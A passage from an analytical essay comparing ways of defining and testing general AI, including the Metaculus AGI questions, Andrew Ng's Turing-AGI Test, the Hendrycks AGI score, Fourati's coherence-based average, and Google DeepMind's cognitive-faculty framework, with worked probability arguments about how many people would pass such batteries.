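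Unlike open dialogue, the I-athlon doesn't reward deception or depend on a judge's skill. The Cognitive Decathlon doesn't either, and it also tests seeing and handling things directly, as Harnad wanted. But neither test lets a judge ask about anything or follow up a suspicious answer. The Decathlon also leaves out nearly all of an adult's knowledge, such as what one would need to discuss Mr Pickwick, because it is set at the level of a two-year-old.

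The I-athlon is meant to test adult abilities, but automatic scoring limits how it can do so. In its "interaction" event, the system receives part of a conversation between other people and must predict what comes next or work out who said what. A system could do this very well without having to defend its own answers.

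## Standards that combine dialogue with other tests

A fixed battery tests every ability on its list, while a conversation lets a judge follow up a suspicious answer. A standard can combine these advantages by requiring the same machine to pass both. The most detailed standards of this kind come from Metaculus, an online platform where people forecast when a machine will first meet them. Forecasts need a definite outcome, so its questions include pass marks, which Newell and Mueller never set for their batteries as a whole.

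Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, requires one system to do four things:

- reliably pass a Turing Test of the type that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, which was for a program that could fool half the judges by text, as the International Herald Tribune (2001) explained
- score at least 90 percent on a robust set of Winograd schemas, sentences with a pronoun whose meaning depends on one word (in "The lorry couldn't go under the bridge because it was too low", "it" is the bridge, but with "tall" in place of "low" it is the lorry)
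- reach the 75th percentile in the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and after training on fewer than ten SAT exams
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the normal controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play

Seven months later, Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, opened a harder question. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy on a prediction market, preserves an older version of its criteria:

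- reliably pass a two-hour Turing Test with text, images and audio, in which the judges have instructions to ask difficult questions and unmask the machine
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from human-readable instructions
- average 90 percent on a knowledge test by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, with at least 75 percent in every subject
- solve at least 90 percent of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming problems, with one attempt at each

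Anthony describes all four parts as easy for a typical college-educated person, although by definition only about a quarter of students reach the 75th percentile. Barnett's parts need only be "completable by at least some humans", which could mean either that each part can be done by someone or that one person can do them all. Hardly anyone could score 75 percent in all 57 subjects of the knowledge test, so on the first reading a single machine may have to do what people can do only as a group. Failing Barnett's battery is therefore poor evidence that a machine lacks general intelligence.

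### What "unified" rules out

Both questions require a "unified" system and define the word in nearly identical clauses, which Andy Matuschak sets side by side in his notes. The system must be integrated enough, for example, to explain its reasoning on a written question, or to report its progress and identify objects while it plays the game or builds the car. This requirement is meant to exclude systems simply "cobbled together" from separate programs, each built for one of the listed tests. Mueller had also wanted to exclude such systems from the Cognitive Decathlon.

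The clause excludes Rook, Reader and Rover in a box with a switch. While Rover was finding a route, Reader would not know what Rover was doing and could not report on it. But suppose Rover wrote down each move and Reader turned the notes into sentences. The box could now report its progress, yet each program would still be useless outside its speciality. The purpose of the clause would exclude this box, while its examples would let it in. (Language models that call other programs raise the same problem, which Google DeepMind's framework has to face too.)

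The rules for Barnett's question are also looser than the list of tests suggests. One demonstration is enough for the conversation and for the car, even though the system is meant to pass the conversation "reliably". A machine with a 30 percent chance of passing each attempt would have a 97 percent chance of passing at least once in ten. The question can also resolve without any demonstration, if the developers state confidently and credibly that their system meets the criteria, or if a majority of a committee made up of Barnett and two AI experts decides that it does. This saves the expense of staging tests that a machine would obviously pass, but it gives weight to the word of a company with an interest in the answer.

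### Which parts machines have passed

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, counted three of the four tests for weakly general AI as passed. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-3 with passing the Winograd schemas, GPT-4 the SAT and GPT-4.5 the Turing Test, which left only the Atari game. These are three different models, so his list doesn't show that one system can pass all three tests. That matters less here than it did for Rook and Reader, because newer language models generally keep the abilities of older ones, so a single model from 2026 could very probably pass all three.

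Each of the three credits is open to dispute, though. OpenAI itself reported in 2020 that GPT-3 scored just under 90 percent on the original Winograd schemas and under 80 percent on WinoGrande, the harder set that Anthony gives as an example. GPT-4's SAT score was high enough, but a model trained on much of the web has very probably seen more than ten SAT exams, and outsiders cannot inspect its training data.

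The Turing Test is the most doubtful of the three. Metaculus administrators interpret the Loebner standard as an adversarial test by reasonably well-informed judges, because transcripts of the contest show judges asking Winograd questions. GPT-4.5, however, passed with lay judges who mostly made small talk. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* considers the Turing Test the hardest of the four parts, since it is the only one with an opponent trying to make the machine fail. The Turing Test may therefore be the main obstacle, although Mollick counts it as done.

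GamesBeat's *OpenAI made a system that’s better at Montezuma’s Revenge than humans* reported in 2018 that the best version of a specialised program found 22 of the game's 24 rooms, and occasionally all of them. The program had practised for far more than 100 hours and could not hold a conversation. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a blog post, counts the weakly general question as resolved "in spirit" since 2020, the year of GPT-3 and of Agent57, an Atari-playing program from DeepMind. But GPT-3 could not play Atari games and Agent57 could not talk, and the "unified" clause excludes such a pair. A trader in Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against a pass because of the game and the demand for one system. Matuschak thought that a specially tuned GPT-4 could manage the other three parts, but that it responded too slowly to play in real time.

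The knowledge test was the first requirement of Barnett's harder question to be met. Google announced in December 2023 that Gemini Ultra had averaged 90.0 percent, though it sampled 32 answers to each question. Interview-level programming problems are easy for current models, but developers now prefer to report harder benchmarks, so a system could be well above the APPS threshold without anyone publishing the score. The San Diego conversations were all far shorter than the two hours Barnett requires.

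The best evidence on whether a system could assemble the Ferrari is indirect. *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI*, a running list of AI milestones, records that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 (July 2026) can control a whole humanoid body and has advanced multi-finger dexterity. Assembling the car requires that dexterity, but also the ability to follow a long set of instructions from start to finish.

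### Forecasts that keep their distance

Metaculus still listed the general AI question as open in early December 2026, with an estimate of 15 April 2030 from about 1,900 forecasters. Just over a year earlier, the estimate had been October 2033. The weakly general AI question was also open in about July 2026, with a median of 3 September 2027 and a range from September 2026 to November 2029.

In July 2023, the Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI was January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the forecast of early 2020, as The Decoder reported. The forecast then moved to December 2026 by December 2024, October 2027 by October 2025, and 23 June 2028 in June 2026. Over three years of rapid progress in AI, the expected wait shortened by only six months, from two and a half years to two. I doubt that forecasters thought AI progress had stalled. They have to predict when somebody will run an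 old Atari game and an adversarial Turing Test on one system and persuade Metaculus to accept the results, which developers have little reason to do.

### How the parts aged

The last Loebner Prize contest took place in September 2019, four months before Anthony opened the Metaculus question. It was part of a public-outreach event described in Swansea University's *Mitsuku wins 2019 Loebner Prize and Best Overall Chatbot at AISB X* (2019). Members of the public judged the chatbots that year, with no judging panel or human contestants. Since no machine can now win the silver medal, Metaculus has to decide what would have won it.

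In 2020, the SAT condition's limit of ten exams was a reasonable way to stop a machine from memorising the test. It makes little sense for a model trained on much of the web, and one later copy of the criteria omits it. The Atari game has a related problem. People have written about Montezuma's Revenge for decades, so a language model's training data may include the layout of the rooms, and it is unclear whether the model would then be learning the game in 100 hours.

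Barnett's criteria have also changed. In a February 2026 copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, the knowledge test requires only the 90 percent average, without the minimum of 75 percent in every subject. High scores in some subjects can therefore again make up for low scores in others in this part of the battery. A system could get every question wrong in five of the 57 subjects and still average 91 percent if it had perfect scores in the rest.

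Newer tests can become outdated even faster. In April 2026 the best models scored below 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles whose rules the player has to work out, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* (2026). By September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7 percent in the standard harness, the software around the model. In another harness, which let it reuse its earlier reasoning, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. Researchers are struggling to invent tests that machines cannot pass, yet the old Atari game is still delaying an answer to the weakly general question, a delay that *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* criticizes.

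Replacing a part can also change what the battery measures. The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge is the only part of either question that requires a machine to learn a skill over many hours, and Barnett's harder question leaves it out. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute describe a 2022 forecasting tournament whose organisers combined Barnett's conversation, knowledge and programming tests with the Atari game instead of the car. That version tests learning but not the use of hands. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises the concern that a rigid model, unable to develop new capabilities for itself, could satisfy Barnett's criteria. This seems right, unless the judges in the two-hour conversation try to teach the machine something.

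### A job in place of an exam

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng (2026) proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" in which learning is central. The test-taker, either a machine or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work and does not reveal it beforehand. For example, the test-taker might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with feedback along the way. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

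Ng still wants the judge to be free to probe anything. He argues that developers tune their models, at least indirectly, to published test sets, and that any fixed set covers only a very small part of intelligence. But the machine being tested doesn't have to pass for a person, so fake typing errors don't help it. It also can't hide an inability by answering "no idea lol", because an operator who said that to a caller would be doing the job badly.

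Ng also hopes to reduce hype about AGI, and he would welcome a competition that every machine failed. He thinks companies justify their predictions by lowering the standard for AGI, which misleads students deciding what to study and executives deciding what to invest in.

A reader on the DeepLearning.AI forum, in *The Batch: Turing-AGI Test*, asks whether any human-designed test can be novel enough to avoid known patterns. Probably none can, but a professional starting a new job relies on known patterns too. Ng's test only needs an assignment that the developers could not specifically prepare for. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) discusses a more basic criticism, from an article in *Science*, of judging AI by whether it can imitate, match or replace a human. Ng's test doesn't require imitation, but it still judges AI by whether it can match a human. That comparison is hard to avoid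 if AGI means ability at roughly human level.

The harder problem is that Ng describes only one assignment, and a machine could be an excellent call-centre operator but a poor bookkeeper. A machine that can do half of all remote jobs has a 50 percent chance of passing one chosen at random, and about a 3 percent chance of passing five in a row. To be reasonably sure that a machine can do more than 90 percent of such jobs, a tester would need 29 straight passes, since a machine that could do exactly 90 percent would have just under a 5 percent chance of passing them all (0.9²⁹). No human professional would pass all 29 either if each job were compared with the work of a specialist in it.

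At three days each, 29 assignments would take 87 days of a machine's time and 87 of skilled people's, besides the judges' work in designing them. Barnett's written tests are far cheaper because a computer can mark them, and only the conversation and the car need much human attention. (Automatic marking isn't always cheap: the GPT-6 Astra run on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $26,000.)

The written tests are also easy to repeat exactly, so researchers can compare this year's model with last year's, but every repetition gives developers another chance to tune their models to the tests. Developers could also prepare for one of Ng's assignments if a judge reused it. New assignments will vary in difficulty, but having a person do the same work provides a fresh baseline each time. Somebody still has to grade the results, and two judges could easily disagree about whether the machine did as well as the person,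 except in jobs with a clear output, such as the number of callers' problems solved.

Ng's test covers sustained work, learning on the job and response to criticism, none of which Barnett's written tests measure. Ng's test includes no physical tasks, because the test-taker works entirely through a computer. Barnett includes only one, building a car, but a machine that could do every remote job might still be unable to do it.

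## The AGI score of 2025: ten abilities, one total

The AGI score, which Hendrycks and colleagues published in October 2025, is a percentage, so it records partial progress, unlike the yes-or-no results of Ng's test and the Metaculus questions. The paper's 33 authors include the CHC researcher Kevin McGrew and Gary Marcus, who had suggested the "Turing Decathlon" ten years earlier. The score compares a machine with a well-educated adult on ten abilities adapted from CHC theory, each worth 10 percent of the total.

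| Ability | A sample task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say whether it takes longer to make a sandwich or bake a loaf | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Count the r's in "raspberry" | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Find the chance that an airline has overbooked a flight | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden rule for sorting cards, then notice when it changes | 0 | 7 |
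| Working memory | Watch a whole film and answer questions about it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Repeat a phone number after two days' worth of other experiences | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses for a pencil as possible in a minute | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find a way to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
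| Speed | Close all the tabs in a browser window one by one | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-4 dates from 2023 and GPT-5 from August 2025. In the first version of the paper, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a total of 58. Their summary table listed 5 points for working memory, but their detailed table listed 4, which is the score the later version uses.

The score leaves out physical skills such as handling objects, because Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure the mind rather than limbs or sensors. It also excludes economic value. They point out that a narrow technology like the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent.

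### How a tester awards the points

The ten abilities divide into 47 narrower ones, each worth a set number of points. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 4 points for induction, 2 for deduction, 2 for working out what other people believe, 1 for planning and 1 for adapting to a changed rule.

There is no official set of questions. The paper describes each task, gives a few examples and often names an existing benchmark, and anyone can then test a machine and mark its answers by hand. Hendrycks and colleagues chose this method because AI companies sometimes train their models on material very similar to a published test. A tester can reword the questions or switch to a better benchmark when one appears, without changing the definition. But two testers may reach different totals for the same machine. The induction points also depend on two unpublished sets of Raven's matrices, so an outsider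 has to find substitutes.

The pass marks vary a good deal. For the science and history points, a machine needs the top grade in Advanced Placement exams, which are roughly university-level tests for American school pupils. About one candidate in five gets that grade. Full marks for induction require a score at the human 90th percentile. The speed tests require only the average score of well-educated adults.

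Some parts offer a choice. A machine gets both science points if it is proficient in any two of physics, chemistry and biology, so it could score 100 percent overall without knowing any biology. Other parts are stricter. A machine gets the 2 points for visual reasoning only if it is proficient at a whole group of tasks, including mental rotation, reading charts and telling the time from a clock face, and it gets nothing for mastering most of them.

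As a result, a near miss can look like total failure. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, give benchmark results that can be set beside the pass marks. (Adam Khoja is one of the 33 authors.)

| Benchmark | What it tests | Pass mark | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPACE | Spatial reasoning | Above 80% | GPT-5: 70.8% on part of the test |
| MindCube | Keeping track of a place seen from a few viewpoints | Above 90% | GPT-5: 59.7% |
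| IntPhys 2 | Judging whether a video is physically possible | Above 85% | Best models: slightly better than chance |
| SimpleQA | Not inventing facts | Under 5% invented | GPT-5: over 30% invented |

GPT-5 got no points for visual reasoning, although its score on the first of these benchmarks was closer to the human average of 88.9 percent than to zero. A zero in the AGI score can therefore mean that a model cannot do something at all or that it does it somewhat worse than people.

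### The zero for memory

The zero for long-term memory storage is the more serious kind. In these tests, the machine receives new material, goes through two days' or a week's worth of other experiences, and must then use the material in a new session without external tools. It might have to recall the names of cartoon aliens, apply a cipher it was taught, or retell the plot of a 3,000-word story. GPT-4 and GPT-5 failed all three groups of memory tests.

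The new session matters because it starts with an empty context window. This window holds the text and other material a language model can process at one time, which may amount to several books. Training fixes the model's internal settings, so afterwards the model can take account of new information only if it is in the window.

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for ways of using a strength to cover for a weakness. In one of their two examples, programmers put an entire codebase into the context window, using a very large working memory in place of long-term memory. In the other, developers connect a model to a search engine so that it can look up facts it would otherwise misremember. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that both methods create a brittle illusion of generality. A long context is expensive, can overload the model's attention, and is not enough for tasks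 that take weeks. Search can find facts, but it cannot replace the ability to remember one's own experience.

People use contortions too. Someone with a poor memory might keep a diary, and an employer may not care how the work gets done as long as it does. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Google DeepMind's framework, takes roughly this view and focuses on how well a system keeps track of information over time, whatever the mechanism. The ban on aids is easier to defend as a way of predicting performance on untested tasks. If a model remembers a conversation only because all of it still fits in its context window, its success today is weak evidence that it will remember the conversation next month. But a tester could also check that by testing the model again next month.

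The ban is also hard to apply. Hendrycks and colleagues would accept a memory module that kept adjusting the model's internal settings. Software such as *Hippocampus* (2026) instead stores an agent's past interactions outside the model, retrieves the relevant ones and puts them in the prompt. Testers could disagree about whether this is an external tool or part of the machine, and up to 10 points depend on the answer.

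### What has changed since GPT-5

Hendrycks and colleagues list scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website, so progress since GPT-5 has to be judged from other tests. The research group Epoch AI scores GPT-5 at 150 on an index that combines many benchmarks, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March 2026, at nearly 159. Newer models have scored higher. The index isn't broken down by ability, so it doesn't show which of the ten have improved.

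The clearest change is in induction. Hendrycks and colleagues relate this part of the score to Chollet's ARC puzzles. Versions of GPT-5 solved between 10 and 18 percent of the second set, ARC-AGI-2. In April 2026, *AI Benchmark Digest* listed GPT-5.5 at 85 percent (Doroshenko, 2026).

Adaptation improved later but very quickly. The score measures it with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the rule changes without warning, and the paper names ARC-AGI-3 as a related challenge. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Replays of games played by GPT-5.5 and a rival model show where they settled on a wrong idea and kept using it, the fault that card sorting is designed to expose. GPT-6 Astra did far better within months, but adaptation is worth only 1 point, so this improvement would barely change the total.

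Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary research and engineering to close every gap except memory storage, which they thought would need a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024. Khoja gave a 50 percent chance that a public model would score above 95 percent by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance that one would by the end of 2030. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

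They also noticed that many of GPT-5's failures had a common cause, which was poor perception. The top models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a matrix test when they received the problems as text instead of pictures, and merely enlarging a puzzle made it harder for them. Difficulty processing images was lowering their reasoning scores. About 18 of the 43 points that GPT-5 missed were for tasks involving images or sound, spread over four abilities, so one improvement in perception could raise several of the ten scores at once.

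### When a total and a strict rule agree

A machine can total 100 percent only by earning full marks on all ten abilities, so a machine with that total also passes every part. If passing a part means earning full marks on it, GPT-5 would have passed two of the ten (mathematics, and reading and writing) and GPT-4 none.

A total below 100 percent lets high scores on some abilities compensate for low scores on others. A machine with a total of T has lost 100 − T points, and in the worst case it lost them all on one ability. Since each ability is worth 10 points, the machine must have scored at least T − 90 on each. A total of 95, the threshold in Khoja's forecast, therefore guarantees at least 5 out of 10 on every ability, but a machine could total 90 with a zero on one of them.

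Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90 percent with full marks for everything except long-term memory storage and a zero for that, and that its "amnesia" would severely limit what it could do. They recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total. They also compare the mind to an engine held back by its weakest component. If that comparison is right, adding up the parts is an odd way to measure the engine's power, because a car without a fuel pump won't run, however good its other parts are.

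### A less forgiving average

In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fares Fourati keeps the ten scores but changes the way they are combined. He uses the generalised mean, a family of averages with one adjustable number, p. For n scores s₁, …, sₙ, it is

M_p = ((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p).

When p is 1, M_p is the ordinary arithmetic mean. As p falls, low scores count for more. M_p approaches the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of the n scores) as p approaches 0, equals the harmonic mean at −1, and approaches the lowest score as p goes to minus infinity. Fourati thinks that the arithmetic mean is too generous and that the lowest score is too crude, since it changes only when the worst ability does. His measure averages M_p over all values of p from −1 to 1.

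The table shows what happens to a pair of scores, 90 and 10, and to the two models' scores. Fourati used the first version of the paper, so his starting score for GPT-5 is 58.

| Average | Scores of 90 and 10 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (p = 1) | 50 | 27 | 58 |
| Geometric (p = 0) | 30 | 0 | 16 |
| Harmonic (p = −1) | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Lowest score | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourati's measure | 31.5 | 7 | 24 |

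GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, so the product of its ten scores is zero, and so is the tenth root. Fourati gets the 16 in the last column because he replaces each zero with one millionth before multiplying, on a scale where full marks are 1. With one billionth, the result would be 8 percent. (His formula, however, uses a scale from 0 to 100, where replacing each zero with one millionth would give 10 percent.) The result depends heavily on the choice of this tiny number, which should be a technicality.

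It matters less for Fourati's final measure, which would fall from 24 to 22 percent for GPT-5 with a true zero. The range of p matters much more. When one score is zero, nearly all the negative values of p contribute nothing, so averaging over p from 0 to 1 would almost double GPT-5's result, to about 45 percent. Fourati chose −1 to 1 as a moderate range, but other ranges are also reasonable.

He supports the 24 percent figure by noting that GPT-5 scored 10 to 18 percent on ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to 24 than to 58. This support is weak because nothing connects the two scales, and it has not held up. On his measure, a system with full marks for nine abilities and a zero for the tenth scores about 38 percent. GPT-5.5 could therefore not have scored above that unless it had acquired a lasting memory, yet it scored 85 percent on ARC-AGI-2.

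Fourati also imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30 percent on memory storage and is otherwise unchanged. Its arithmetic mean rises only from 58 to 61, but its geometric mean rises from his figure of 16 to 55. The geometric mean therefore rewards work on the weakest ability, as he intends. But a memory score of just 1 percent would already raise it to 39, so more of the gain comes from moving from no memory to almost none than from almost none to a usable amount.

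Strict averages also depend heavily on where one ability ends and the next begins. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that older versions of CHC theory treated memory storage and retrieval as a single factor. If the AGI score combined them too, GPT-5 would get 20 percent for the combined ability and have no zeros. Its arithmetic mean would rise from 57 to 61, and its true geometric mean from 0 to 54. Dividing abilities further has the opposite effect. When Fourati takes a weighted geometric mean of the parts of on-the-spot reasoning, GPT-5 drops from 70 percent to 19, entirely because of its zero for adaptation and half marks for induction.

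The case for any of these averages rests on the factual claim that a very weak ability holds back the others. Fourati cites evidence that limited working memory and slow processing constrain people's reasoning. In machines, whether this happens seems to depend on the ability and the task. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics despite its zero for lasting memory. Without that memory, it would probably do badly as a personal assistant, because it would have to be told everything again each morning. A poor sense of rhythm wouldn't matter for either task, so a formula that penalizes every zero equally is too harsh for rhythm, though it is right for memory.

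### How many people would pass every part

The alternative to averaging is to require a pass on each ability. We can check this rule by applying it to people. Suppose people take ten tests, their scores follow a normal distribution, and the pass mark on each test is the median, so half of people pass it.

If the scores were independent, the chance of passing all ten would be ½ to the tenth power, or 1 in 1,024. But people's scores are correlated, which raises the chance. If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, the chance is 1 in 11.

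The proof is short. Draw eleven independent numbers, Z₀, Z₁, …, Z₁₀, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Let a person's score on test i be

Xᵢ = (Zᵢ − Z₀) / √2.

The same Z₀ is subtracted in every test score. Each score has mean 0 and variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Any two scores have only Z₀ in common, so their correlation is ½, as required. The person beats the median on test i when Xᵢ is above 0, that is, when Zᵢ is greater than Z₀. So the person passes all ten tests exactly when Z₀ is the smallest of the eleven numbers. Each of the eleven is equally likely to be the smallest, so the probability is 1/11. For n tests, the same argument gives 1/(n + 1).

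A correlation of 0.5 is on the high side, since it implies a general factor that accounts for 55 percent of the variance, near the top of the usual range for people. Even so, ten out of eleven people would fail a test of general intelligence that only required them to be at least average in all ten abilities.

Moving the pass mark changes the result enormously.

| Pass mark on each test | People who pass all ten, if scores are independent | If every pair correlates at 0.5 |
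|---|---|---|
| 90th percentile | 1 in 10 billion | about 1 in 600 |
| Median | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 11 |
| 10th percentile | 35% | 60% |
| 5th percentile | 60% | 75% |
| 1st percentile | 90% | 93% |

Part of the AGI score fits these assumptions fairly closely. Its ten speed tests use the average well-educated adult as the pass mark, and its six fluency tests, such as listing uses for a pencil, roughly do the same. If scores on these tests had a correlation of 0.5, only 1 well-educated adult in 17 would get all 16 points. The real share may be lower, since scores usually correlate less within a select group than in the whole population. Other parts have higher pass marks. In one memory test, the machine is shown a list of 10 to 20 words and has to recall at least 90 percent of them after two days' worth of other experiences, which few people could do after a single look.

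Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a score of 100 percent describes a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, not just someone with a degree. Nearly every professor would score lower. This is a serious problem for the claim that a machine scoring below 100 percent is not generally intelligent, though not for the claim that a machine scoring 100 percent would be.

If general intelligence requires passing every part, the pass marks must be near the bottom of the normal human range. With pass marks at the 1st percentile, 93 percent of people would pass every part. But a machine could then qualify by doing no better than Plodder, the program that barely passed every test and clearly falls short of a well-educated adult.

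A better rule combines a low pass mark on each ability with an average total. If a candidate had to beat the 1st percentile on all ten tests and the median on the total, almost exactly half of people would pass, because hardly anyone with an above-average total falls into the bottom 1 percent on any test. The machine with 90 percent and no memory would fail. This rule addresses the valid part of Fourati's complaint without requiring anyone to be average at everything. It still fails people whom the normal distribution doesn't describe, such as a blind person taking a visual test.

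### Equal weights

Hendrycks and colleagues give every ability 10 percent of the total because they don't know which ones matter most in a machine. A psychologist would give extra weight to on-the-spot reasoning, which strongly predicts people's results on other tests. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that it predicts as much about AI, but they say other weights could be reasonable.

The total depends heavily on how the abilities are weighted and which ones are included. If each ability could count for anywhere from 5 to 15 percent, GPT-5's score could range from 43.5 to 70.5 percent. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also bases a measure of generality on CHC theory, but it evaluates memory and speed separately. If the AGI score left them out too, GPT-5 would score 77 percent.

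Two results don't depend on how the ten abilities are weighted. GPT-5 equals or beats GPT-4 on every ability, so its total is always at least as high, and a machine with full marks on every ability always scores 100 percent. Equal weights are therefore harmless in a definition of AGI but unreliable for measuring the distance to it. A headline that GPT-5 was "57 percent of the way to AGI" would depend on the convention of weighting all ten abilities equally.

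The smaller weights within each ability are harder to defend than the equal 10 points given to each ability. A model that can't plan at all loses 1 point, the same as one with no musical judgment, while a model that can't recognize speech loses 4. Aguilera Briones points out that the ten abilities are fixed in advance, so a company can't announce AGI after choosing the ones its model is good at, but somebody still had to choose the weights and adapt the tests.

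### Speed

Of the ten abilities, speed seems to fit a definition of intelligence least well. If a machine takes an hour to give an excellent answer, a faster chip could produce the same answer in a minute, but it would be strange to say that the chip had made the machine more intelligent. The objection affects more than speed's 10 points, because the six fluency tests are also timed.

CHC theory includes speed because people differ in it and the differences are related to their other abilities, which is a poor reason to include it in a test of machines. A better reason is that some tasks must be done quickly. In conversation, a reply that comes a minute late is a failure, and Matuschak thought GPT-4 was too slow to play an Atari game. But this justifies a time limit on each task that needs one, not ten separate points for reaction times.

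GPT-5's 3 points illustrate the difference. Khoja and Hiscott report that it read, wrote and calculated much faster than people, but was slower at some tasks with images, sounds or a computer mouse. It also sometimes reasoned at length about questions that needed no reasoning. The testers are right to count that time against it if they want to know how well it would work alongside a person. An untimed test would better show whether it has the ability at all.

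### Abilities borrowed from people

The CHC list comes from studies of people, so it may not divide a machine's abilities in the right places. GPT-5's weak visual processing lowered its scores in four categories, which suggests that the divisions sometimes don't fit. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that people are the only example of general intelligence we have. They also don't need the human pattern of correlations to hold for machines, because they test each ability directly. They use CHC theory as a checklist to make sure that nothing important is missing, much as Simpson and Twardy used it to look for gaps in the Cognitive Decathlon.

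*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* lists 16 broad abilities from McGrew's account of the theory, including smell, touch, the sense of one's own movement, and physical coordination. The AGI score drops those four and adds the ability to generate pictures and videos. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that this is a direct computation for a machine but often requires tools for a person. They include it because they consider turning ideas into images an important part of intelligence today. They may be right, but this is their judgment about what general intelligence requires, not a finding about human minds.

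The examples are also more culturally specific than the theory. They are all in English, and the knowledge questions lean towards the United States. In one, the machine has to complete a line of "White Christmas". In another, it hears a piece of video-game music and has to say whether most people in the country would know it. Someone educated in Lagos or Seoul could reasonably get both wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest adapting the tests to other languages and cultures. Testers could do this easily enough, because the definition isn't tied to particular questions. But the results would be harder to compare, because a machine might count as a well-educated adult in one country before it did in another.

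## Google DeepMind's framework and what counts as one system

Five months after the AGI score appeared, Ryan Burnell and twelve colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a test battery with no total score. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* divides human thinking into ten faculties and compares a machine with a sample of people on each. Eight are basic, and the other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composite because they draw on several basic ones.

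| Faculty | What it covers | Nearest part of the AGI score |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in images, sound and text | Visual and auditory processing |
| Generation | Producing text, speech and actions | Writing, speech and image generation |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters and ignoring distractions | Working memory, in part |
| Learning | Gaining knowledge and skills from experience or teaching | Long-term memory storage |
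| Memory | Keeping track of information over time | General knowledge and long-term memory |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions | Deduction and induction |
| Metacognition | Monitoring and controlling one's own thinking | None |
| Executive functions | Planning, resisting impulses, changing approach | Planning and adaptation |
| Problem solving | Solving problems in particular fields | Mathematics |
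| Social cognition | Understanding social situations and responding well | Working out what other people believe |

The matches are rough, but they show how differently the two batteries weight abilities. Planning and adaptation together earn 2 points out of 100 in the AGI score, but in DeepMind's framework they make up most of a faculty. Burnell and colleagues don't count speed as a faculty, because it depends partly on chips and networks, but they want testers to record it for every task. The generation faculty includes controlling a robot's body, which the AGI score leaves out. They also accept that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently, so one that can't see would not necessarily fail.

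### Ten percentiles

To build a profile, testers give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so the system cannot have seen the answers in training, and an independent party should check the tasks and the results. The testers give the same tasks to a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. They get the same instructions, answer format and tools as the system. The system's score on a faculty is the percentage of these people it beats.

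Burnell and colleagues describe three example profiles, all of hypothetical systems:

- The first system is below the human median on at least one faculty. It has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle in some real situations.
- The second is above the median on all ten, and will probably do well in many real situations.
- The third is at the 99th percentile on all ten, so it can match almost anyone in the sample on anything tested. Even then they would want further scrutiny, since no sample captures the full range of human ability.

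They don't say which profile would count as AGI. But the second and third both require a pass on every part, with different pass marks, and neither lets one faculty compensate for another. (Compensation can still happen inside a faculty. The simplest way to score perception is to combine all the perception tasks, in which case excellent hearing could make up for poor sight.)

Few people would have either of the better profiles. If scores on any two faculties have a correlation of 0.5, only 1 person in 11 beats the median on all ten faculties, as with the ten tests in the previous section. The other 10 people would have the profile that indicates "significant cognitive weaknesses". On the same assumption, about 1 person in 100,000 would reach the 99th percentile on all ten faculties, so a sample of a few thousand people would probably include nobody who matched the third system.

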